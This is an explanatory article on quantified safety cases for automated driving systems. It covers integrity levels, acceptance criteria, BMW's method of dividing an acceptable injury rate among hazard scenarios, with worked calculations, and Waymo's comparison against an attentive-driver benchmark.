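# Quantified safety cases for the collision decisions of self-driving cars

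## What a safety case claims about a driving decision

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several industries wrote safety cases before carmakers did, often only after a disaster made people ask why the system had been considered safe. Developers of self-driving cars now write them for the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without human control or supervision. A quantified safety case includes numbers for how often a dangerous situation arises, how likely the vehicle is to react wrongly, and how severe the injuries are when it does. These numbers matter most when a collision is near and the vehicle has to brake, steer or do both.

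*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, builds a safety case. It takes its definition of a safety case from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which ties the argument to "a given application in a given environment". A case for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams therefore does little to show that a taxi is safe in a city centre. The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for.

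The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so a safe car can still pose some risk. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The engineering standard calls a risk unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". A calculation can therefore give the size of a risk, but people still have to decide whether to accept it.

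Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use a simplified braking decision to explain the framework behind BMW's first ADS, a system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Set out as a safety case, their example has three lines:

- Claim: when a pedestrian appears in the lane, the car detects them early enough to come to a full stop.
- Argument: the car brakes whenever at least two of its three sensors (camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) detect the pedestrian, so a single missed detection does no harm.
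- Evidence: in 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, one sensor missed nobody, another missed one person and the remaining one missed two.

Outsiders tend to overlook the middle line, the argument. Two misses in a thousand would be an alarming record for a car that relied on one sensor, and only the argument combines three such records into a claim about the whole vehicle. For driver assistance, manufacturers could simply collect the documents that the standards prescribe. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says this is not enough for automated driving, where developers must also explain how the evidence shows that the system is safe. Regulators have moved in the same direction. The UN's vehicle forum built its June 2026 regulation for driverless systems around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing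 fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system on the road and may favor evidence that supports it. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite it as a reason for publishing their approach. However, they did not publish the safety case itself, so outsiders can examine the reasoning but not the results.

### Faults and performance insufficiencies

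A braking decision involves three parts of the ADS. Perception turns sensor signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The decision policy uses that list to choose speed, braking and path. Control turns those choices into brake pressure and steering angle. If the car hits the pedestrian, the cause may lie in any of the three parts, and a bystander could not tell which.

Werling and colleagues name four causes that can each make a car brake for no reason: a programming error, a flipped bit in the hardware, a learned component misclassifying an object, and a leftover error in the software that estimates motion. The first two are faults, because something in the system is broken. The last two are performance insufficiencies, because the component works as built but its output is still wrong.

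Carmakers have separate standards for hazards caused by malfunctions and hazards that arise when systems work as specified. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), or ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems but not the nominal performance of those systems. Werling and colleagues give the example of a pothole. If the specification does not require the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, so an engineer who follows ISO 26262 has nothing to assess.

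ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers incomplete specifications and components that perform inadequately. A decision policy can fall under this standard or ISO 26262. If the car passes a row of parked vans at full speed because nobody specified otherwise, the specification is insufficient even if the code is correct, and ISO 21448 applies. If the specification requires the car to slow down and a bug prevents it, ISO 26262 applies.

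The procedure in ISO 21448 is a loop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out its steps. Developers specify the system, look for behaviour that could hurt someone, and set a limit on the risk that may remain. They search for the weaknesses behind that behaviour and the conditions that trigger them, and change the design until the limit looks achievable. Then they test the system in known dangerous situations and in driving meant to reveal unknown ones. After release they monitor the fleet, partly to check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right.

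ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that engineers will resolve every error they find, which is not possible for perception. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. No current perception system meets it every time, and engineers can only make the misses rarer and measure how many remain. ISO 21448 separates these misses from faults such as a crashed program because the two call for different measures. Werling and colleagues would rather treat them together, since much of the development work is the same and keeping two frameworks consistent takes effort. They are recommending their own framework, but they are right that a design with voting among three sensors protects the car against both a crashed program in one channel and a missed pedestrian.

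### How engineers class a hazard

Once developers have listed the ways the vehicle could hurt someone, they decide how strict the work on each must be. The older scheme for deciding this comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* lists ISO 26262 among the standard's industry-specific versions. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each representing a range of permitted failure.

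| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A demand is an event to which the system must react, such as a car cutting in. IEC 61508 applies the hourly column to continuous tasks, such as keeping a distance from the truck ahead, and to demands that come more than once a year. Each lower level allows ten times as many failures. Werling and colleagues reprint this table with the levels mislabeled "ASIL". Levels 1 to 4 are SILs, and ASILs, the car industry's own levels, work differently.

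ISO 26262 defines four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A lower grade, QM (quality management), covers hazards that need only ordinary good practice. Engineers grade each hazard by severity (S, how bad the injuries could be), exposure (E, how often the vehicle is in the situation) and controllability (C, how well the people involved could still prevent the harm). They then look up the level in a table in the standard, without having to calculate a permitted failure probability.

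An example from Werling and colleagues shows the difference. In a traffic jam, a car has stopped between two lanes. The vehicle ahead of the automated car steers around it, and the automated car will hit the stopped car unless it reacts. Werling and colleagues assume this happens once in 50 hours of driving, so they grade exposure E2. Controllability gets the worst grade, C3, because nobody else can avert the crash, and severity is S3 because the crash can kill. The table gives ASIL B for these grades, the second lowest of the four levels.

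They also work the example in probabilities. To keep deaths from this one scenario to one per billion hours, they let the system fail in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is one failure per 100 million hours, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. They chose their figures for clarity more than realism, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact values. A modest ASIL can go with a very demanding failure rate, so it is a mistake to read "ASIL B" as a probability.

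Engineers keep using levels because they have no generally accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. A level selects a set of development methods that worked in past projects, and engineers rely on those methods to keep faults rare.

Controllability matters much less once the car has no driver. With lane-keeping assistance, even a driver with both hands on the wheel cannot control a violent turn of the steering, so Werling and colleagues rate this hazard ASIL D. A simple limit on steering force, which needs no complex perception, deals with it. The driver will probably correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so that hazard drops to QM. The developer might then accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, a rate that test drives can check.

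This arrangement stops working at Level 3 of the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation. At Level 3 the person in the driving seat may look away until the car requests a takeover, and at Level 4 the ADS does not rely on a person at all. No one can be relied on to correct the gentle drift in time, so perception and control have to be good enough to prevent it. A little controllability remains, because ISO 26262 also counts the reactions of other road users. The driver behind may brake and the pedestrian may jump back, but the car stopped between two lanes will not move out of the way.

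The lack of a driver also means that developers can drop fewer behaviours from the analysis under ISO 21448. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, developers may drop a behaviour if every hazard it leads to is either generally controllable or harmless.

### Acceptance criteria

An integrity level fixes how carefully engineers must work. Whether they may release the finished vehicle depends on an acceptance criterion, the level of risk or other test that it must meet first. Betschinske and colleagues find four common ones in ISO 21448:

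- Positive risk balance: the automated vehicle causes less harm than human drivers would in the same driving.
- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable": the developer keeps reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost out of proportion to its benefit.
- GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*: the new system is, taken as a whole, at least as good as the one it replaces.
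- Minimum endogenous mortality: the new system adds no significant risk of death to the risk that people already face.

These criteria can give different answers for the same car. A car that causes less harm than human drivers has a positive risk balance, but it fails ALARP if its maker left out a cheap safety improvement. A car can also be as safe as anyone can reasonably make it today and still be less safe than a human driver. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton, then in charge of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, points out that one can regard automated driving as a fundamentally new technology rather than a replacement for the driver, in which case GAMAB has no obvious baseline for comparison. He also writes that ALARP judgements rest partly on good engineering practice, whereas Betschinske and colleagues class all four criteria as quantitative.

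To make a criterion testable, developers translate it into a validation target, a value that a test can meet or miss. ISO 21448 gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which may brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The criterion is that such false braking must be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Analysts divide the distance that all vehicles cover in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, apply a safety factor, and use the result to calculate how far the test vehicles must drive.

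Betschinske and colleagues call the average risk to society macroscopic and the risk in a single scene or scenario microscopic. Traffic statistics describe macroscopic risk, but a decision policy acts in single scenes, so a quantified safety case has to connect many separate braking decisions with one rate of injury.

### Collisions that no manoeuvre can prevent

A collision is unavoidable from a given moment if no braking or steering still available to the vehicle can prevent it. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h with traffic on both sides needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 36 km/h. The choice of moment matters because the same car, had it already slowed to 30 km/h, would have stopped within 7 metres.

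Situations like this fit badly into a safety case. The usual requirement, as Werling and colleagues word it, is "The System shall avoid a collision in scenario X", with an integrity level attached. No decision policy can meet this requirement when the pedestrian is 10 metres away, so it cannot be used to tell a good policy from a bad one. If the car starts braking another 0.3 seconds later, it hits the pedestrian at about 46 km/h. The added delay may kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have had a broken leg, but both collisions count as the same failure on a pass-or-fail test.

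Werling and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They record the distance at which each sensor detects an obstacle, not just whether it did so in time, because a late detection can still greatly reduce the speed of a crash. But they exclude from their evaluation unpreventable collisions caused by other road users' misconduct.

When a collision is unavoidable, the vehicle's decision can still affect how much harm follows, and to whom. If the next lane holds a cyclist instead of a car, swerving may spare the pedestrian and injure the cyclist. In the University of York post, Burton proposes that the vehicle should "prevent a possible accident or mitigate the damage". Braking from 50 to 36 km/h counts as mitigating the damage, but the proposal does not specify whose injuries to reduce when the vehicle cannot spare everyone.

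### Four views and three disputed points

There are four competing views of what a safety case must show. BMW's engineers start from an acceptable injury rate and divide it among hazard scenarios. Other developers try to show that the vehicle performs better than a benchmark driver, which is a model or statistic of human driving. A third approach builds risk limits into the decision policy, so that they constrain every choice of speed and path. Finally, some argue that manufacturers have duties to people that they can't meet just by keeping the average risk low.

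The views differ on three points, one for each line of the pedestrian example. The claim depends on which collisions count against the vehicle, and hitting a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead may or may not count. The argument requires sensors to fail independently, since voting helps little when fog impairs two of them at once. A thousand encounters are useful evidence only if they cover the situations that matter, and they may not include a child running out from behind a van at dusk.

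## Dividing an acceptable injury rate among hazard scenarios

Before BMW could sell its traffic-jam system, its engineers had to show that it would injure fewer people than human drivers do. People get hurt so rarely per hour of driving that even a substantial test fleet would need many years to produce a useful count of injuries. Engineers call this problem the approval trap. Werling and colleagues instead set a tolerable injury rate for the whole vehicle and give a share of it to each hazard scenario, a type of traffic situation in which a wrong reaction by the vehicle can injure someone. They then convert each share into a failure probability per demand, the chance that the system reacts wrongly when the scenario occurs. Engineers can break that probability down further into targets for single components, which they can test.

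BMW used this framework to develop, release and gain approval for its Personal Pilot L3. The paper's illustrative numbers are enough to check the reasoning, but not to judge how safe the actual car is.

### The rate for the whole vehicle

Accident researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). Werling and colleagues reduce it to three levels: light or worse (grade 1 and up), severe or worse (grade 3 and up) and fatal (grade 5 and up). Each level includes the worse ones so that its probability always rises with impact speed. The probability of only a light injury starts to fall once speeds are high enough that most crashes cause worse injuries.

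Hypothetical accident statistics for human drivers show 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours of driving. That is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour and 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. At every severity level, the automated system's rate multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1 must be lower than the human rate. With a factor of 2, its rate of severe or fatal injuries must be below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Because the system must meet the limit at each level separately, a large drop in light injuries cannot make up for extra deaths.

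Every later number in the method scales with the acceptable injury rate, and there is more than one defensible way to choose that rate. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) derives different limits for occupants and other road users on German motorways. Occupants choose to use the system and benefit from it, so their limit can be somewhat above today's death rate, at 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometre. Other road users gain little directly, and each of them meets more automated cars as the fleet grows, so their limit for each vehicle becomes stricter. At about 1.6 million vehicles in Germany, it becomes stricter than the occupants' limit. A limit that suits the first few thousand cars may therefore be too lenient for a mass product.

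Some engineers prefer not to have to agree on a tolerable number of injuries. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a conference preview, describes a criterion that instead requires developers to make a critical event so improbable that they expect none during the product's lifetime. However, the hourly limit on such events then depends on how many cars the company expects to have on the road.

### From a scenario to an injury rate

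Suppose another car abruptly changes into the lane just ahead. For brief events like this, Werling and colleagues calculate the injury rate as a product of four factors:

injury rate = scenario rate × failure probability × collision probability × injury probability

The scenario rate is how many times per hour the situation arises, estimated from data from customers' cars. The failure probability is the chance that the system reacts late or not at all. The collision probability is the chance that this failure leads to a crash, calculated with simple formulas or simulations. The last factor is the chance that a crash injures someone at the level in question, based on accident statistics and crash simulations.

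Other situations, such as following a truck, last for a while. In the truck example, the first two factors become the share of driving time that the car spends behind trucks and the number of failures per hour during that time. The rest of the formula stays the same.

Adding up the results for all scenarios gives the vehicle's injury rate. BMW calculates it this way. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) does too, multiplying exposure, crash probability and injury severity for each scenario in the ODD and summing the products. ISO 21448 contains a reverse version, which starts with an acceptable rate of harm and derives an acceptable rate of the behaviour that causes it. Betschinske and colleagues warn that this version covers only one kind of wrong behaviour at a time. If late braking and a wrong steering movement can both cause the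 same harm, developers have to add the two contributions. The version also treats each probability as a known value, with no allowance for measurement uncertainty.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer. In an invented case, half of all encounters happen at low speed, with a failure probability of 1 in 10 million and a 2% chance of death in a crash. The other half happen at high speed, where the figures are 9 in 10 million and 18%. The averages are 5 in 10 million and 10%, and their product is 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per encounter. Calculating each half separately and then averaging gives 8.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is 64% more, because failures are more likely at high speed, where crashes are also deadlier. To deal with this problem, Werling and colleagues advise engineers to split such a scenario into narrower ones, choose deliberately pessimistic values, or use the more detailed simulation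 described below.

The scenario rate has its own weakness, because the car influences which situations it gets into. For example, other drivers are more likely to cut in front of a car that leaves a long gap. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticizes an earlier risk model on the grounds that exposure to a class of scenarios cannot be independent of the system that is driving. Rates from human-driven cars may therefore be too high or too low for an automated one. Werling and colleagues accept that automated cars could change how often scenarios occur, and rely on monitoring the fleet after release to detect such changes.

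### Accept the risk, change the product or write a requirement

To find out which scenarios need attention, the engineers first assume that the system does nothing. They set the failure probability to 1 and calculate how many injuries would follow.

One of their examples is a tree that falls onto the motorway between the automated car and the vehicle ahead. They suppose Germany has had one reported case in ten years, and to be cautious they assume one every five years. From this rate, the length of the lanes and the small gap between vehicles in a jam, they estimate that a car meets this situation 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. If the car never reacts, always crashes and causes a severe injury in one crash out of ten, it causes 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour. That is 0.4% of the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so they accept the risk and write no requirement for falling trees.

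Automatic lane changes, by contrast, have a very low permitted failure rate, because a car spends so much time in positions where a wrong lane change would cause an accident. In the example, the engineers judge that the planned sensors cannot meet that rate, and they remove lane changes from the product. Werling and colleagues write that changing the product usually reduces risk more than anything else. Such a change can also tighten the target, because human drivers may have fewer accidents in the driving that remains.

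The real product also had a narrow range of use. According to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026), it did not work in construction zones, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3 °C, and it cost €5,110 in Germany. BMW dropped it from the revised 7 Series in 2026 because too few customers had ordered it to make it profitable. auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* cites expensive sensors and heavy validation work for a function with such limited use. This does not count against the safety calculation, but it does show a limit on the second option, since each restriction that makes the safety case easier also reduces what the manufacturer can offer customers.

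If the engineers can neither accept the risk nor eliminate the situation through design, they write a safety requirement for the vehicle and assign it an integrity level.

### The partly blocked lane

The main example is the car stopped between two lanes, which an automated car meets once in 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour. Werling and colleagues define the scenario so that a car that keeps to the middle of its lane always crashes, giving a collision probability of 1. They put the chance of death at 0.1, based on statistics on crashes in which only part of the car's front strikes the obstacle.

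| Factor | Falling tree | Partly blocked lane |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios per hour | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻² |
| Failure probability, if the system does nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Collision probability | 1 | 1 |
| Injury probability | 0.1 (severe) | 0.1 (fatal) |
| Injuries per hour | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³ |

A system that ignored blocked lanes would kill someone every 500 hours. The engineers therefore give this scenario a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour and solve the formula for the failure probability:

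10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The system may fail in one encounter out of two million.

No formula determines a scenario's budget. In the example, the budget is a tenth of the human death rate, so ten scenarios with the same budget would together reach the human rate, before any safety factor. Werling and colleagues treat these shares as provisional. If one scenario proves harder than expected, engineers can give it some of another's budget, as long as the total stays within the limit. This flexibility is an advantage over judging each hazard alone, but it also means that a product can be approved even if a scenario misses its first target.

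### How many clean encounters the target needs

Engineers could estimate a failure probability by dividing failures by trials. After ten trials without a failure they would get zero, which nobody should believe. Werling and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate instead, meaning that they start from an assumption about the probability and update it with each observation:

estimated failure probability = (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

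The method initially assumes that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With no trials the estimate is 1/2, after ten clean trials it is 1/12, and after a thousand it is about 1 in 1,000. More data move the estimate towards the observed frequency. For failures per hour, the rule is (failures + 1) ÷ hours, so 2,000 hours of lane-keeping without a failure give an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The cautious figure for falling trees is consistent with this rule, since it counts one case in ten years as two.

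The car needs about two million encounters without a failure to bring the estimate for the blocked lane down to 5 × 10⁻⁷. A single failure doubles the number of encounters needed. At one encounter every 50 hours, two million would take 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of non-stop driving in traffic jams. Re-enacting the scenario two million times on a test track is also unrealistic.

Even two million clean encounters is a lenient requirement. The formula gives the average of the values that the failure probability might have, and after two million clean encounters there is still a 37% chance that the true value is above the target. Being 95% sure that it is below the target would take about six million. The average is the right quantity for predicting the expected number of injuries, so it is reasonable to use it, but a regulator who wants assurance about this one car may reasonably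 ask for more. Betschinske and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 does not define how much confidence a test must provide.

The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative to the even starting assumption, puts more weight on very small values. With no failures, it would roughly halve the estimate, so one million encounters would be enough. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the even assumption until there is an accepted method for including earlier knowledge. On this point, the BMW framework takes the more cautious option.

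Werling and colleagues rely on redundancy because the number is so large. If the car decides whether to brake by a vote of three sensor channels, each channel can be far less reliable than the whole system, and engineers can test a channel's lower reliability target in thousands of runs instead of millions. In their example, they re-enact the blocked lane 1,000 times on a test track, with conditions drawn from fleet data, and the three channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times.

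The paper misprints the three estimates as about 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000. The formula, with 1,002 in the denominator, gives about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. With the correct values, and if the channels fail independently, the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters, which is 22 times the permitted probability. The printed values would give 1.1 in 10 million, well within the limit.

### What the simulation found

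Counting misses leaves out late detections, which can be just as dangerous. Werling and colleagues therefore simulate the blocked lane 100,000 times. Each run has five steps:

1. The program draws the circumstances from distributions fitted to fleet data: the car's own speed, the type of the stopped vehicle (72% cars, 28% trucks), its angle and how far it juts into the lane.
2. For each of the three channels, it draws the distance at which that channel detects the obstacle. This distance tends to be shorter under some circumstances, such as high speed.
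3. The car brakes when the second channel raises the alarm. From that point the program subtracts the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and an allowance for inaccurate braking.
4. It calculates the impact speed as √(v² − 2ad), where v is the speed before braking, a is the deceleration of 7 m/s² and d is the distance left for braking.
5. It converts the impact speed and the masses of the two vehicles into a probability that someone in either of them suffers an injury of the given severity.

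The probability that someone suffers a severe or fatal injury, averaged over all runs, was 5.60 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At 0.02 encounters per hour, the injury rate is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The human rate for all scenarios together was 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the rate for the blocked lane alone was more than seven times the whole budget.

Most of this risk comes from cases in which the car brakes too late. Two sensor channels both miss the obstacle completely in about 1 encounter out of 100,000, and even if every such miss caused a severe injury, these misses would account for only a fifth of the total.

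The result has a margin of ±1.08 × 10⁻⁵, which accounts only for the randomness of the draws. If the fleet data are unrepresentative or the injury model is wrong, the true risk can lie well outside it. A run of 100,000 encounters also contains only about one complete miss by two channels, too few to learn much about the worst crashes. Werling and colleagues note that the simple version of the simulation can handle millions of runs, so this weakness is easy to fix.

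They then looked for the inputs that drove the risk and found that the car's initial speed dominated, while better control of the brakes would have made little difference. According to their formula, a car at 16 m/s (58 km/h) needs 18 metres of braking to stop, so if a late alarm leaves it 10 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 39 km/h. At half the speed, it needs less than 5 metres and stops in time. The sensors also tend to detect the obstacle from further away at the lower speed.

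The engineers capped how much faster the automated car could drive than the vehicles in the neighbouring lane. The fleet data suggested that cars stop between lanes because traffic in the neighbouring lane is congested, so the danger arises when the automated car drives much faster than that traffic. The engineers rejected two other remedies. Filtering the sensor signals caused much of the delay, but without the filter the car would brake for obstacles that do not exist. Lowering the system's top speed would have made it unavailable too often.

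The cap leaves the car's emergency reaction unchanged and lowers its speed earlier, before anything is in its way, as a driver does when passing a queue. Once the vehicle ahead has swerved and the sensors have reacted late, even the hardest braking may not prevent a crash, but a lower speed beforehand means that fewer encounters reach that point. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a safety case about collision decisions, because engineers who began their test with the emergency would have looked to faster sensors or stronger brakes instead.

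Werling and colleagues say they chose the cap to keep the total risk within the budget. They report neither the cap's value nor the remaining risk, so the example shows how to find a remedy but does not prove that this one is sufficient. They also warn that a measure against one danger can create another. For instance, a more sensitive emergency brake can cause more false braking throughout the drive.

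### Software faults stay outside the numbers

None of these figures accounts for programming errors. The simulation varies how late the sensors detect an obstacle and how well the car brakes, but it assumes that the vote-counting program works as specified. Werling and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that the program is simple.

Engineers can repeat a test to measure how often a sensor misses obstacles. A programming error, however, gives the same wrong result whenever its trigger occurs, and engineers don't know how often that happens until they have found the error. They will then correct it, so the rate they measured will no longer apply.

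The framework therefore leaves software faults to the process rules of ISO 26262. For the voting program at ASIL B, these rules include an automatic check of the source code and tests that run every line and every branch. At this level the standard does not require a calculation of random hardware failures either. Werling and colleagues write that, from experience, such measures make faults rare enough for the given level, but they give no number.

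An error in one sensor channel does little harm because the other two can outvote it, but an error in the voting program can stop the car from braking even if all three channels detect the obstacle. Meeting the target of one failure in two million encounters therefore depends partly on a small program that nobody has tested two million times in traffic. Because the program votes on only three yes-or-no signals, engineers can test all eight possible combinations, although these tests could miss timing errors.

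The omission also biases the comparison with human drivers in the automated car's favor. Accident statistics count crashes from all causes, including technical defects, while the automated car's calculated rate excludes software faults. The safety factor may cover the difference, but nobody can tell by how much without a figure for software faults.

The complete rate can be measured only once the cars are in use. Junietz and colleagues consider a statistical proof of safety impossible before release, and describe selling few cars at first and watching them closely as a way to control the risk. BMW monitors its fleet, and Werling and colleagues report that the system is performing as expected, but publish no figures. At the human rate in their example, a fleet would drive 6.7 million hours for each severe or fatal injury, so a small fleet could run for years without an accident and still not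 show whether the calculation was right.

### Why an ASIL is not a failure rate

The blocked lane has a target close to the strictest class of IEC 61508, yet it receives only ASIL B. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for finding the level, in which engineers add the class numbers for severity, exposure and controllability. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. The blocked lane is graded S3, E2 and C3, which add up to 8. Its relative rarity lowers the level by two steps. The target is so demanding because of the limit on the total risk that the vehicle may pose, which the sum does not include.

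ISO 26262 has a tolerable risk built into its tables. Werling and colleagues reconstruct it as on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D hardware, but developers cannot replace it with another value. For a developer who has promised to do better than human drivers, this fixed level may be too lenient on roads where people drive very safely and stricter than necessary on roads where they crash often. The exposure classes cause another problem. A car that spends 400 hours a year in traffic jams meets a blocked lane eight times, while one that spends 2,000 hours meets it 40 times. The second car could move into a higher exposure class and from ASIL B to C, although both pose the same risk per hour. The tables also rate each hazard separately, so a product with a hundred hazards gets the same levels as a product with ten, even though the injuries add up.

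The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the driving into scenarios. If they split the blocked lane into ten narrower scenarios, each occurs a tenth as often and may fall into a lower exposure class, which would reduce the required integrity level without making the road safer. In the probability calculation, the risks of the ten scenarios still add up to the original risk. Warg and colleagues argue that the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 does not directly suit an automated car, because such a car may face a vast number of relevant situations and its own decisions alter how often it is exposed to them. Their proposal, which is close to BMW's, sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence.

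The levels also fail to match the actual risk when components are redundant. ISO 26262 lets developers meet an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B components if the two are sufficiently independent and each meets the requirement by itself. A sensor that misses one obstacle in a thousand does not meet it by itself, so BMW's engineers have to develop every channel to the full level, even though a vote among the channels would catch a fault in any one of them.

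Werling and colleagues would like a revised or new standard to attach a failure probability to each ASIL, as IEC 61508 does for its own levels, and to let developers set the acceptable risk separately. The blocked lane would then receive a level that matches its target. Engineers still could not measure whether software written to that level achieves the required failure probability.

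## Comparing the vehicle with a human benchmark

BMW's method works only if engineers can list the dangerous scenarios and estimate how often each one occurs. This is much harder for Waymo's taxis, which drive through city centres at all hours among pedestrians, cyclists and double-parked trucks. Waymo puts each new version of its ADS through several tests of the whole vehicle, rather than trying to add up the risk from each scenario. Many of these tests compare the vehicle with human driving, and senior staff then judge the results together.

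Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues set out the twelve criteria behind this judgement in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). They write that a full numerical sum of risks from such different sources of harm is "not currently achievable".

### Why Waymo does not add up the risk

In their 2023 paper on Waymo's safety case, Favarò and colleagues divide hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle and its sensors and computers. Behavioural hazards come from the way it drives, and operational hazards come from running the service, including maintenance and remote assistance. The twelve criteria cover all three classes. Four of them directly concern collision decisions: collision avoidance testing, predicted collision risk, interactions with vulnerable road users, and high-severity risks. The others cover system safety analysis, cybersecurity, verification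 of requirements, blocked traffic, traffic rules, software bugs, the handling of known risks, and monitoring in service.

The results of these tests come in different units. Predicted collision risk is a rate per million miles, while the cybersecurity review is based on how hard an attack would be and how much damage it could do. Other criteria depend on whether staff have finished required work. Waymo would need a common unit, such as injuries per mile, to add these up, and nobody has a credible way to convert a security weakness into that unit.

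A reliable estimate of the overall crash rate would not be enough for Waymo, because a car can have a low rate and still fail every time in one rare situation. Tests of individual situations are not enough either, since a car can do well in every situation that engineers thought of testing and still crash too often. Favarò and colleagues therefore want evidence about both the overall rate and single events, and they call choosing between them a false choice.

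The owner of each test method recommends targets and reports the results. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. No criterion formally outranks another, and a single failing result seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases. The board can also approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding dense fog, starting with part of the fleet, or capping the number of miles. These restrictions limit the expected harm even if the crash rate is somewhat worse than predicted.

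This approach lets Waymo use evidence that does not fit into a formula, but it is harder to check than BMW's. A critic who disputes one of BMW's assumptions can change the assumed value and recalculate, but Waymo has published no rule for weighing a weak result with cyclists against a strong one with cars.

### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Collision avoidance testing covers emergencies that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian jumping from the back of a delivery truck. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used it before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Engineers recreate each conflict in simulation, usually from sensor data recorded on a test track. They then run the new software and a benchmark driver through the same conflict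 and compare the outcomes.

Waymo's benchmark driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger as it develops. No real person drives like this all the time, because everyone looks away from the road now and then.

The first part of the model sets the response time, using data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. It depends on the ramp-up time, which is how long the surprising event takes to unfold:

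response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Drivers react quickly to a pedestrian who leaps into the road because the danger is obvious almost at once. They take longer to react to a car that drifts slowly out of its lane. If the intercept were 0.4 seconds and the slope 0.5 (both invented), NIEON would respond after 0.6 seconds to an event that unfolds in 0.4 seconds, and after 1.4 seconds to one that takes 2 seconds.

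Waymo adjusts the difficulty of the test by changing the intercept. Lowering it is roughly like choosing a group of attentive drivers who react faster, and Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second the driver takes to react.

The second part of the model is the evasive action. The simulation tries braking without steering, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best of the three outcomes. This makes NIEON harder to beat than a human driver, who has to choose one action without knowing how it will end.

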